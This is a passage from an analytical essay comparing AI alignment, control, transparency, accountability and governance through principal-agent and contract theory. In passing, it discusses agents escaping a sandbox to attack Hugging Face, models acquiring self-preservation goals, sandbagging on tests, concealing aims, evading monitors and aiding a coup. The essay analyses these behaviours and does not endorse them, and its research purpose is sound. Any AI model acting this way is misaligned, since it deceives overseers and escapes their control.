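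Criminal law is less simple because, as Ohm pointed out, criminal statutes traditionally depend on proving human intent. The more an account stresses that the agents acted on their own, the harder it is to show that any person meant them to break in. A prosecutor would therefore prefer the facts about governance and a defence lawyer those about alignment, though both sets could be true.

So far, the public has much better evidence about why the agents joined the attack than about why OpenAI's staff let the test continue. Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to examine seven questions, all about the models, their instructions and behaviour, and the test. Their remit excluded the safeguards and the company's response, which OpenAI says it is still reviewing itself. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. Two experts quoted by Common Dreams complain that no government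 agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate, and they want a federal body that can compel documents and testimony. Toh (2026), in *How Congress Should Investigate Threat from Rogue AI Agents*, also wants the government to examine systemic failures with a view to regulation.

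## Whether the five problems share one structure

The break-in at Hugging Face fits the weak form of the one-problem claim, because all five descriptions of it concern agents that OpenAI had given a task and was not watching closely. So do most of the other cases, such as a lender that leaves loan decisions to a program or an army that leaves the choice of targets to a drone. The exceptions include the novelist's question about her books and governments' efforts to keep powerful chips from a rival, neither of which depends on delegating anything to a model. The weak form holds for most central uses of the five words, but not for control over AI or for every demand for transparency.

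The middle form, that the five problems have the same structure, needs a further argument, and the main one is about delegation.

### The argument from delegation

1. Each of the five words concerns a task that somebody has delegated to an agent.
2. Agents may have other aims than their principals, and they know things their principals don't.
3. This arrangement recurs between a user and a model, between the public and a developer, and between a state and an industry.
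4. So the five problems are parts of one principal-agent problem.

If the argument works, each word should have a counterpart at every level.

| Word | User and model | Public and developer | State and industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment | The model does what the user wants | The developer builds what the public wants | The industry serves the state's policy |
| Control | The user can stop the model | Officials or courts can stop a release | The state can restrict or halt production |
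| Transparency | The user can see what the model did | The public can see test results | Inspectors can see inside companies |
| Accountability | No clear counterpart | The developer answers to a court | Companies answer to a regulator |
| Governance | The user's company has rules for agents | Laws cover the release of models | Laws and standards cover the whole industry |

Most of the table is easy to fill in, so the argument rests on more than wording. The cell for accountability between user and model is empty, because people have to answer for what a model does.

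### Insured drivers and a goldmine

The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Contract Theory* (2016), a popular guide to that year's economics prize, uses car insurance to explain the problem. A fully insured driver may become careless, but only because his interests differ from the insurer's and the insurer can't see how he drives. Full insurance would do no harm if all drivers were careful anyway, and an insurer that could see every careless act could cover true accidents in full and refuse to pay for recklessness.

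*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates the usual remedy with a goldmine. In a version of its example, a miner has a two in three chance of finding gold worth $2,000 if he works hard, and a one in three chance if he doesn't. Otherwise he finds $500 worth. He considers the effort of working hard equivalent to losing $10, and the owner sees only the gold. A fixed wage gives him no reason to work hard. If the owner pays a bonus *b* for a good find, hard work raises his expected pay by *b*/3, so any bonus above $30 makes it worthwhile. The mine's average income then rises from $1,000 to $1,500, while a bonus just above $30 costs the owner about $20 on average.

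Economists call the miner's hidden laziness "moral hazard". They use "adverse selection" for cases where one side hides information before the deal, as when a seller knows his used car is faulty. Rauba and colleagues argue that both arise with AI agents, even when the principal is another model. A model that hands out subtasks sees its helpers' reports but not everything they read. A model that conceals its aims during testing is much like the car seller.

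### Contracts that leave things out

A bonus works for the miner because gold is easy to weigh, but most jobs are harder to put into a contract. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares contracts with reward functions, the formulas that score a model's behaviour in training. A complete contract would state what the agent receives for every action in every circumstance, and nobody can write one. Even a seemingly complete agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten.

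Reward functions leave things out for similar reasons. Designers can't think of everything, extra detail takes time and money, and there are some goals that nobody knows how to train a model towards. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that misspecified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". Designers should therefore plan for them, as people who write contracts plan for gaps.

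One lesson they take from economics is that rewarding the measurable part of a job can damage the rest. Teachers whose pay depends on test scores may neglect creativity. Courtesy to other drivers is harder to score than speed, so a self-driving car with a strong reward for speed may drive less courteously. A weaker reward for speed might produce better driving overall.

Law and custom add terms to a person's contract that nobody wrote down. A robot rewarded only for carrying boxes across a room will knock over a vase in its path. A person whose contract mentions only boxes will walk round the vase, because if she broke it she might have to pay for the damage, lose her job or feel ashamed. A fixed rule about vases wouldn't help the robot much, since breaking one may be right if the boxes hold equipment for trauma patients. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that AI systems will need to work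 out what a community would condemn, which is a different task from learning what one user prefers. An employee sent to find a passport number would probably have known not to read forty personnel files, even if she had never seen the policy.

When a contract doesn't cover a situation, somebody still needs the right to decide. The economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished between formal authority, the right to decide, and real authority, the ability to put the decision into practice. A manager who may overrule her staff but doesn't know what they are doing has only formal authority, as does a person who has a stop button but doesn't know when to press it. Alignment, control and transparency therefore have close counterparts in the theory of contracts, which is good evidence for the middle form.

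Economists' results about delegation may not apply to AI. Robin Hanson, in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, argued that fears of losing control of AI don't fit those results. Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal agent literature tell us about AI*, reply that economists have hardly studied the relevant case, in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. They found only two papers that model it. Most models also assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent and that courts enforce the contract. Small changes in the assumptions can change the results.

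Hanson answered that people can make this complaint about any theory, and that the burden of argument lies with those who think AI is radically different. His answer seems fair for the travel agent, since the company understands its own policy and can cancel the agent's account. It is much less convincing for a system that can think of actions its principals have never imagined.

### Objectives, information and principals

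The fullest recent case for a shared structure comes from LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*. He defines value alignment as a problem that can arise whenever a person delegates a task to an AI system and either the system's objective differs from the person's true objective, or one of them has information the other lacks. Misalignment can then vary along three axes:

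- **Objectives:** how well the system's formal goal captures what the principal wants.
- **Information:** how far people can observe and check what the system does.
- **Principals:** whose interests count, and how far they conflict.

LaCroix's main example is predictive policing. The stated aim is to reduce crime, but a program can't observe future crime, so it learns from past arrests. Arrests partly reflect where the police have been, so the program sends more officers to streets they already patrol heavily. They make more arrests there, which appear to confirm the prediction. The residents can't inspect or correct the program, and their interests have little influence on its design.

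LaCroix then assigns institutions to each axis. Safety boards, regulators and liability rules influence objectives. Audits and incident reports spread information, and public consultation and democratic oversight widen the set of principals. This scheme covers most of what people discuss under the five words. He concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance.

His account supports the middle form but not the strong one, because he holds that reducing misalignment on one axis doesn't guarantee reducing it on the others. The account also explains why some systems are easier to align. For example, AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, has a narrow goal that scientists can state precisely, and few people have conflicting interests in the program.

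The definition is very broad, though, because almost every delegation involves unequal information, including hiring a plumber. It therefore identifies where misalignment might occur, not where it has. LaCroix also counts everyone a system affects as a potential principal, although the people on the heavily policed streets delegated nothing to the program.

### Direct and social alignment

*Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) deals with affected people by separating two kinds of alignment. A system has direct alignment if it pursues goals consistent with its operator's, and social alignment if its goals are consistent with society's, taking into account everyone it affects.

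In one of their examples, Mark builds a program that recommends posts to keep people on a social network for longer. It also increases political polarisation. If this dismays Mark, the program has failed at direct alignment, because he gave it too narrow a goal. If he finds out and carries on, the program has done what he wanted, and the failure is one of social alignment, even though the program and its effects are the same. The travel agent likewise had direct alignment if its operator was the employee, but not if its operator was the company.

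Korinek and Balwit describe two steps: society sets norms for operators, and operators direct their AI systems. If both steps worked perfectly, the systems would need no rules of their own. Because either can fail, they think society should increasingly impose norms on AI systems directly, for example by requiring lending programs to be unbiased. A careless or unscrupulous operator could then do less harm.

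This is close to the middle form, since social alignment looks like direct alignment, with society replacing the operator. But direct alignment mainly needs better ways to identify, convey and carry out a goal, while social alignment needs institutions to settle conflicts between the operator and everyone else.

### A million tasks

Suppose an agent carries out a million tasks a year, and one in 10,000 leads to an unauthorised attempt, such as opening a barred folder. Checks stop 90 per cent of these attempts, so

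successful attempts = 1,000,000 × 1/10,000 × (1 − 0.9) = 10.

Better alignment that halves the number of attempts cuts successes from 10 to 5. Better control that raises the share stopped from 90 to 95 per cent has the same effect. If the developer is liable for $1 million per success, it has a financial reason to make either improvement, since either would cut its liability from $10 million to $5 million.

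Disclosure lets outsiders estimate the number. An auditor who reads a random tenth of the records should find about ten attempts, from which she can estimate a total of about 100. But she has a 35 per cent chance (0.9¹⁰) of seeing none of the ten successes, so the developer should also disclose failed attempts. Governance sets how many successes are allowed. If a regulator permits five a year, the developer can comply through either improvement.

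The calculation assumes that better training removes equal shares of the attempts the checks would catch and the attempts they would miss. If the 50 attempts it removed were all clumsy ones that the checks would have stopped anyway, ten would still succeed.

A shared outcome supports only the weak form. The five words in the example look like parts of one problem because the things they name all affect one number. Road deaths depend in the same way on drivers' habits, brakes, speed limits, accident statistics and compensation law, but we do not conclude from this that a brake designer and a judge have problems with the same structure. The middle form therefore still depends on the premises about delegation.

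### Whether a model has aims

If a model has no aims, the comparison with an employee seems to fail. The miner wanted an easy life before anyone hired him, but an artificial agent has no interests of its own, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, and LaCroix agrees that it has no inherent values. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) likewise grants that most present-day agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though it expects this to change when agents act for many different people and for one another.

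The best reply is that the argument needs only a modest sense of "aim". Korinek and Balwit call something an agent when it is useful to describe it as pursuing goals. Describing OpenAI's agents as trying to find out how the scoring worked is useful because it explains why they attacked Hugging Face and not a bank. A conflict doesn't require selfishness either. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that when designers train a system on a reward that differs from what people want, the system and the people pursue different things. *Teaming Up with AI* (2026) adds that an AI inherits goals from several sources, and that some of these goals contradict each other.

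Rauba and colleagues go further and claim that models have acquired goals nobody gave them, such as preserving themselves. Much of their evidence comes from simulations in which a model was given information that it would soon be replaced. These simulations are better evidence of what models can do under pressure than of the goals they usually pursue, but the modest reply doesn't depend on them.

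Some of the conflict also comes from the company that sells the agent. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) observes that charging by computational effort creates moral hazard, because the customer sees the result but not how the agent reached it. The company may profit from wasted work even if the agent has no preference either way.

So the premise about aims still holds, but the standard remedy for conflicting aims may not work. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) reports the legal scholar Kolt's argument that the incentives, oversight and enforcement people use with human agents may not work on AI agents. Korinek and Balwit think the contrast between human and AI agents is smaller than it looks. Parents and military leaders try to change what people want as well as rewarding them, and programmers often have to work around systems they can't rewrite. This is a good defence of the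 shared structure, but in practice a regulator can influence a developer directly with a fine, whereas to change a model it has to get somebody to retrain it.

### Whether there is one public

The mine's owner wants gold, and the theory takes that as given. At the level of the public and the developer, the principal may have no consistent wishes at all. Suppose a company's staff vote on whether its travel agent may open personnel files freely, must ask first, or may never open them. They form three groups of equal size:

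| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Open freely | Ask first | Never open |
| B | Ask first | Never open | Open freely |
| C | Never open | Open freely | Ask first |

Two of the three groups prefer "open freely" to "ask first", two prefer "ask first" to "never open", and two prefer "never open" to "open freely". Whichever rule the company adopts, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described this possibility in 1785. Kenneth Arrow later proved that if a method of combining people's rankings meets a few modest conditions, it can fail to produce a consistent ranking unless one person dictates the result.

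Korinek and Balwit reply that society doesn't need a complete ranking. People agree, or nearly agree, that it is good to save lives and bad to discriminate actively against minorities. An AI system is socially aligned if it respects the rankings people generally agree on, and elsewhere society may leave people free to choose. Larger groups usually agree on less, but even humanity as a whole nearly agrees that it should avoid extinction. LaCroix replies by building disagreement into the theory as the principals axis. He accepts that a fair process can reduce conflict on that axis, but it would not correct a badly specified objective or make an opaque system easier to check.

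These replies work well for AI takeover and killing, but less well for the personnel files, where the staff disagree and the agent still has to act. Korinek and Balwit describe resolving such conflicts as a fundamental goal of governance. That task comes before delegation, so governance includes a problem that the mine's owner doesn't have.

### People who delegated nothing

The forty colleagues didn't ask the agent to do anything. LaCroix would count them as principals because the agent affected them, but this changes the meaning of the word. A principal normally complains that her own agent served her badly, whereas the colleagues complain that a stranger's agent read their files.

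A better reply is that they are indirect principals. As citizens, they delegate power to a legislature, which allows companies to use AI agents on certain conditions. If the conditions are too weak, the legislature has served them badly. This is often true and gives them a reason to demand better laws. But it doesn't cover people without a vote, such as children or a hotel owner in another country. It also misdescribes injustices in which the majority got what it wanted. If most voters had approved of searching personnel files, the forty would still have had a complaint.

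Korinek and Balwit use the word "externality" for an AI system's effects on people who haven't agreed to them and receive no compensation. They want society to take these effects into account through impact assessments, taxes, prohibitions and legal rights. They also warn that adding up everyone's welfare may leave out ethical considerations that matter to society, and they recommend rights as a way to protect people while leaving room for disagreement.

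An externality can occur without any failure of delegation. A factory manager may follow the owner's orders perfectly, hide nothing from her and still fill the neighbours' houses with smoke. Carlier and Davidson similarly say that risks AI developers impose on everyone else belong more naturally to public economics than to agency theory.

Serving a principal badly is different from harming an outsider. Calling society the principal of every factory and every AI developer would make the middle form true by definition, but it would hide that difference by treating the smoke as disobedience. The principal-agent account fits direct alignment, control and the transparency people need to supervise AI. It also fits accountability when the forum is the principal. It doesn't fit what the company owes the forty colleagues, so the middle form is true of only part of what the five words cover.

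## Whether progress on one is progress on the others

The strong form of the one-problem claim could be true even if the middle form is false, because one measure can help with problems that have little in common. Better street lighting, for example, may reduce both burglaries and road accidents. So the limits of the principal-agent account don't refute the strong form. It has to be tested directly, by looking for cases where people succeed at one aim and fail at another, or where work on one aim sets back another.

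### Success at one aim and failure at another

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a primer on how AI companies govern internal use of their own models, describes a scenario in which an executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next system. Without suitable oversight and accountability, they could begin using it to consolidate power. A small group with highly advanced AI might not need the many conspirators that a traditional coup requires.

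A coup is much easier to hide when it needs fewer people. Suppose it needs 100 people, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that nobody reports it is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. With five people and an AI system that never reports them, the chance is 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. The plotters rely on the system to do what they ask, so better alignment with them makes the coup more likely to succeed, and a successful coup would probably leave them accountable to no one.

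A defender of the strong form can reply that this is the wrong kind of alignment, since a system with what Korinek and Balwit call social alignment would refuse to help. That is true, but such a system would have to resist the people who run the company, who would then have less control of it. The defender's better argument is that strong oversight inside the company would protect against takeover both by the plotters and by the AI itself. The plotters would have to trust the AI with jobs that officials used to do, and few people would be left to check on it, so a secretly misaligned system could take power for itself.

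Control without alignment already exists on a small scale. Researchers sometimes train a misaligned model on purpose, as Anthropic did with its flawed training environments, and keep it away from the public. As long as the containment works, they control the model even though it is still misaligned. Studying it may teach them how to align other models, but that research is a separate task from containing it.

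A developer could also publish its weights, training data, test results and reports of every incident, and still be accountable to no one because the courts in its country wouldn't hear complaints against it. The hotel owner could read exactly how the developer's agent cancelled her guests' bookings and be unable to do anything about it.

Accountability can likewise fail to make a system safer. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a one in 1,000 risk each year of an accident that would do $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $5 billion a year. The developer is liable for all of it but can't lose more than it owns, so its own expected loss is only $10 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $100 million a year would therefore be a bad investment for the developer, even though it would save society far more than it cost. Compulsory insurance would help, but only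 up to the amount that insurers could pay.

These cases show that progress on one aim does not always bring progress on the others. They are much weaker evidence against the claim that it usually does, because most are hypothetical and nobody has counted how often such combinations occur.

### Trade-offs between aims

Jha and colleagues argue that work on one kind of alignment can set back another. Their main example is training that reduces a model's tendency to make things up, which makes the model more reliable at its tasks and less likely to spread misinformation. But people who fear an AI takeover worry about overly competent systems, and may object to this training unless it comes with specific countermeasures. They may have the same objection to increasing a model's situational awareness, its knowledge of what it is and what is happening around it. Greater awareness could prevent some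 mistakes, but could also help a model recognise a test and underperform on purpose.

The conflict is more complicated for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A developer might reduce it by giving the model better access to facts, which could also increase its situational awareness. Or the developer might train the model to refuse to help users with pseudoscientific theories. Someone worried about concentrated power could object that this lets companies and their models override what users believe. A model that never contradicted anyone would avoid that objection, but would leave some users more convinced of their mistakes.

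People who agree on the goal can also face a conflict. Researchers found racial bias in facial recognition programs, including IBM's, and more varied training data could reduce it. IBM had also tested facial recognition with New York's police. If the police use such a program against darker-skinned people, making it more accurate could harm the people the researchers wanted to protect.

Other conflicts arise because it is easier to check that a model does a fixed task well than to check that it avoids every way of going wrong. Jha and colleagues point out that a model can get better at mathematics and become less factually accurate, citing OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, which made things up more often than GPT-4.5 on the PersonQA test.

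Made-up statements are a less convincing example of a conflict within alignment than the others. People who worry about takeover object that reducing them makes a model more competent, but that objection would apply to almost any improvement in a model's abilities. They also have a reason to welcome this one, since a model that makes things up is harder to supervise. Jha and colleagues treat the size of the effect as an open question and suggest measuring whether work that reduces made-up statements also improves the abilities a model would need to scheme against its overseers.

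Jha and colleagues consider the view that a single ideal unites every kind of alignment, and the more modest objection that the ideals rarely conflict. They accept that some work should please everyone, such as outside evaluations that could catch hidden backdoors, unreliable products and dangerous aims. But evaluations vary so much that officials may order the wrong one, and Jha and colleagues have found no published argument that the ideals are broadly complementary. They answer the complaint that they have no data on research trends by saying that researchers must separate the concepts before anyone can measure conflicts between them, and that figures on who works with whom can't show whether two goals conflict. They therefore call Roytburg and Miller's proposals to unify the fields premature.

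They are right that the concepts have to come first. But by the same reasoning, their examples show only that conflicts are possible. Both sides of this dispute still need evidence of how often conflicts occur.

Some trade-offs between safeguards have firmer support. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh cite findings that methods for reducing a language model's toxic speech can bias it against marginalised groups. They also cite a proof that making a model both robust and private is harder than achieving either alone. Training a model against a monitor of its reasoning can also reduce transparency by making the reasoning less informative.

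In *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*, Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) model the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness as a game between a defender, an attacker and an AI that gives public advice and is less limited than either in computing power or information. They find a fundamental trade-off in giving advice that helps the defender when the attacker can read it too. As Großmann summarises the result, if the AI can't tell well-meaning users from malicious ones, any advice that fully helps the well-meaning users also helps the malicious ones.

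He illustrates the difficulty with a model asked to build a secure chat program. The model notices a previously unknown flaw in widely used code and finds an unusual way around it. The model hasn't attacked anything, but the workaround may show an attentive reader where the flaw is. Developers have a similar problem when they publish details of their safeguards. A full account of how a monitor works lets researchers check it, but it also lets other people plan how to evade it. Showing the details only to auditors reduces the danger, but then the public has to trust the auditors.

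### Groups of aligned agents

Großmann argues that alignment "does not compose", meaning that a group of aligned agents may not itself be aligned. His evidence includes an experiment in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (2026), by Shen, Zhu and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic. They compared single agents with teams whose members had different roles, communicated with one another and shared a goal.

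In ten of the twelve tasks, a client asked a consultancy for a business proposal. Each task came from a case in which a US federal agency had taken action against a company. In one, a regional bank wanted to increase its market share and profits, an aim Countrywide Financial had pursued through discriminatory lending that led to a large settlement. In the teams, managers, specialists and interns emailed one another and produced one proposal. The single agent got a list of the same roles and had to simulate the team's discussion before writing its own proposal. Another model graded the proposals for business value and ethics, using a rubric based on Claude's constitution.

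The other two tasks were to write software. One was a recommender for a collection of news articles in which false stories tended to attract more views. The other was a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, when treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging them.

With Claude Opus 4.1, the teams did better than single agents at business and worse at ethics. In consultancy, single agents scored 2.92 points higher on the seven-point ethics scale, partly because they refused more often and a refusal earned a perfect ethics score. Without the refusals, the gap was still 2.27 points. Human raters who judged 74 of the proposals found the same pattern, with average ethics ratings of 0.38 for teams and 0.72 for single agents on a scale from 0 to 1.

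The transcripts suggest two causes. Managers divided the work into narrow pieces, and an agent that only had to forecast revenue didn't consider who might get hurt. Some agents with broader roles raised concerns, but the others ignored them and then left them out of later emails. In one software run, an agent that had written a fairly balanced ranking method approved a colleague's plan to maximise misinformation. Having a reviewer may have made things worse, because each agent could leave the ethics to somebody else.

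Shen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a newer model, Opus 4.5. The table gives the difference in ethics score between teams and single agents, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Task | Opus 4.1 | Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.483 | −0.045 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.154 | −0.007 |
| News recommendation | −0.142 | −0.142 |

Großmann uses this study to argue against the idea that alignment carries over from agents to groups, but the comparison between models partly supports that idea. In two of the three settings, the newer model almost removed the penalty for working in a team. In the news task, it made teams and single agents more careful by the same amount, so the gap remained. Progress on individual alignment therefore seems to have sometimes carried over to teams. A developer would still have to test the team, because it could not have identified the exceptions from the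 single agents alone.

The pattern also varies between companies' models. Sonnet 4, another Claude model, showed a similarly large gap, but GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics both alone and in teams. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against OpenAI's own specification, they found differences in only some scenarios. GPT-5-mini worked poorly in teams, partly because it couldn't send emails in the right format.

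Großmann acknowledges that none of the studies he cites shows that the agents were perfectly aligned before they interacted, so a team may only have brought out faults its members already had. Another of his examples, by De Marzo and colleagues, partly avoids this problem by counting an agent as aligned if it follows its own default position. Pressure to conform could lead a whole population of such agents to adopt the opposite position. This shows how a group can depart from what its members would do alone, though following a default position is very different from following human values.

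Little work on the collective safety of many AI systems draws on both AI safety and AI ethics. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined 163 papers for connections between the two fields, and only six discussed the subject.

### Gradual disempowerment

Agents can also cause harm collectively without forming a team. Großmann notes that many institutions depend on some tasks being tedious. Hundreds of people might once have taken the trouble to comment on a proposed rule. If everyone has an agent that will write a comment on request, the office that proposed it could receive far more comments than it can read, even though each agent did only what its user wanted.

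Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, extend this kind of argument to the whole of society. They use "alignment" for the degree to which any system, including an economy or a state, satisfies what people want. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states serve people fairly well at present, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. People keep them that way explicitly, for instance by voting and choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because these systems need human labour and thought.
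3. If AI replaces that labour and thought, people lose both kinds of influence.
4. Where these systems already reward outcomes that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. The systems affect one another, so companies that profit from replacing people can use their wealth to influence laws and public opinion.
6. People could end up unable to command resources or influence events, perhaps permanently.

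The implicit influence is the more original part of the argument. Consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of US output, and wages have taken about 60 per cent for over a century. People's needs shape an economy like that because people do most of the work and most of the buying. A government funded by taxes on AI companies would have less reason to care what its citizens thought. The coup scenario depends on the same change, because rulers have less to fear from people refusing to cooperate if they no longer need that cooperation.

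People could gradually lose control to AI systems even if no system sought power or disobeyed anyone. A company that insisted on close human supervision might lose business to one that let its agents decide, so each company could have a good reason to hand over a few more decisions. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions won't be enough to prevent this, and that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan that would.

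People might notice and try to stop it, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the ordinary remedies would weaken together. Voters might want to protect jobs, for example, but the companies replacing workers would have more money to spend on politics, and AI could give states more influence over what voters believe. This shows why resistance would be hard, but not that it would fail. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and remained one afterward, so a government doesn't necessarily lose interest in its citizens when it gains another source of income. But Norway still needs its people to work, so its example tests only part of the argument.

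*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises gradual scenarios, including this one, for assuming that AI progresses without interruption while people lose power. That assumption needs defending. If millions of people lost their incomes, unrest or a lack of customers to pay for the next generation of AI could slow the process, though such a society would not be a success. Großmann also considers the view that AI is a "normal technology", whose effects will continue to depend on people and institutions. He agrees, but points out that institutions also change as they adapt to what AI can do.

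Whether gradual disempowerment counts against the strong form depends on the level at which people make progress. People might still lose their influence even if every agent obeyed its user, every off switch worked and every company paid for the damage it caused. But better individual alignment could also help them keep it, since an honest assistant could warn its user about what was happening and help her organise with others. Kulveit and colleagues give good reasons to think that this wouldn't be enough, but those reasons don't rule out that it would help.

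### Work that serves several aims

The best evidence for the strong form comes from work that produces information. Suppose researchers find a reliable internal sign that a model is about to break a rule. The developer could use it to find which part of the training caused the behavior, and an auditor could use it to check the developer's claims. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found that AI ethics and AI safety researchers already use some of the same tools. One is the autoencoder, a program that learns a simpler description of complicated data. Ethics researchers have used it to find bias in how a model represents people, and safety researchers have used it to find concepts that a model uses.

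Incident reports can also help several groups. An account of the break-in at Hugging Face shows how agents got out of a sandbox, which can help engineers build better safeguards. It also shows that staff let the test continue after an alert, which can help legislators write better rules. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh see auditing and incident reporting as common ground that few researchers have used.

They also found that both communities study where training data comes from, though for different reasons. Ethics researchers want to know whether a developer used copyrighted or abusive material, while safety researchers ask what a model has memorised and how well it handles new situations. The novelist could use a good record of the training data to answer her question about her books, and an evaluator could use the same record to check whether it included the test questions.

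Evaluation is the most widely shared concern. Among the papers that Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh examined for connections between the fields, about three-quarters from each side discussed what evidence a safety claim needs. A test that seems to detect whether a model believes a statement may instead detect something simpler, such as the word "not". A better way to find such mistakes would help people who test for discrimination as well as those who test for deception.

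These examples make it plausible that progress often carries over, but each benefit depends on somebody using the information. To use it, an auditor needs access to the model, and the novelist needs the developer to show her the record. Progress in finding out what a model does also carries over more easily than progress in making it obedient, because the findings can help almost everyone who has to deal with the model, while obedience mainly helps whoever gives the orders.

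### Sorting the pairs

The five aims form ten pairs. The table sorts them by how they usually relate, though the boundaries are a matter of judgement.

| Relation | Pair | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Usually help each other | Transparency and accountability | A court or regulator needs facts before it can judge |
| | Transparency and governance | Incident reports show which rules failed |
| | Governance and control | Somebody needs the authority, and the duty, to stop a system |
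| | Governance and accountability | Rules can require a company to explain itself and impose consequences |
| Largely independent | Control and accountability | A court can make a company pay even if nobody can stop its agent |
| | Alignment and governance | Good rules don't teach anyone to train a model, and an obedient model doesn't settle who may give it orders |
| Can conflict | Alignment and control | A model that refuses harmful orders gives its user less control |
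| | Alignment and transparency | A model may become better aligned and harder to monitor, as OpenAI reported of GPT-6 Astra |
| | Alignment and accountability | A system loyal to a small group can help it escape the courts |
| | Control and transparency | Details of a safeguard can help people evade it |

Progress on one problem can hinder another, even when the two usually help each other. For example, a law that made passing a safety test a complete defence against liability would be a form of governance that reduced accountability. Other pairs can conflict but may still help each other much of the time. Interpretability can support alignment, and an engineer needs information about an agent to control it.

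The relationship between alignment and control is the hardest to judge, because the two would depend on each other far more closely if a system were too capable for any safeguard to hold. Even then, the conflict over refusals would remain, because people would still disagree about whose orders the system should refuse.
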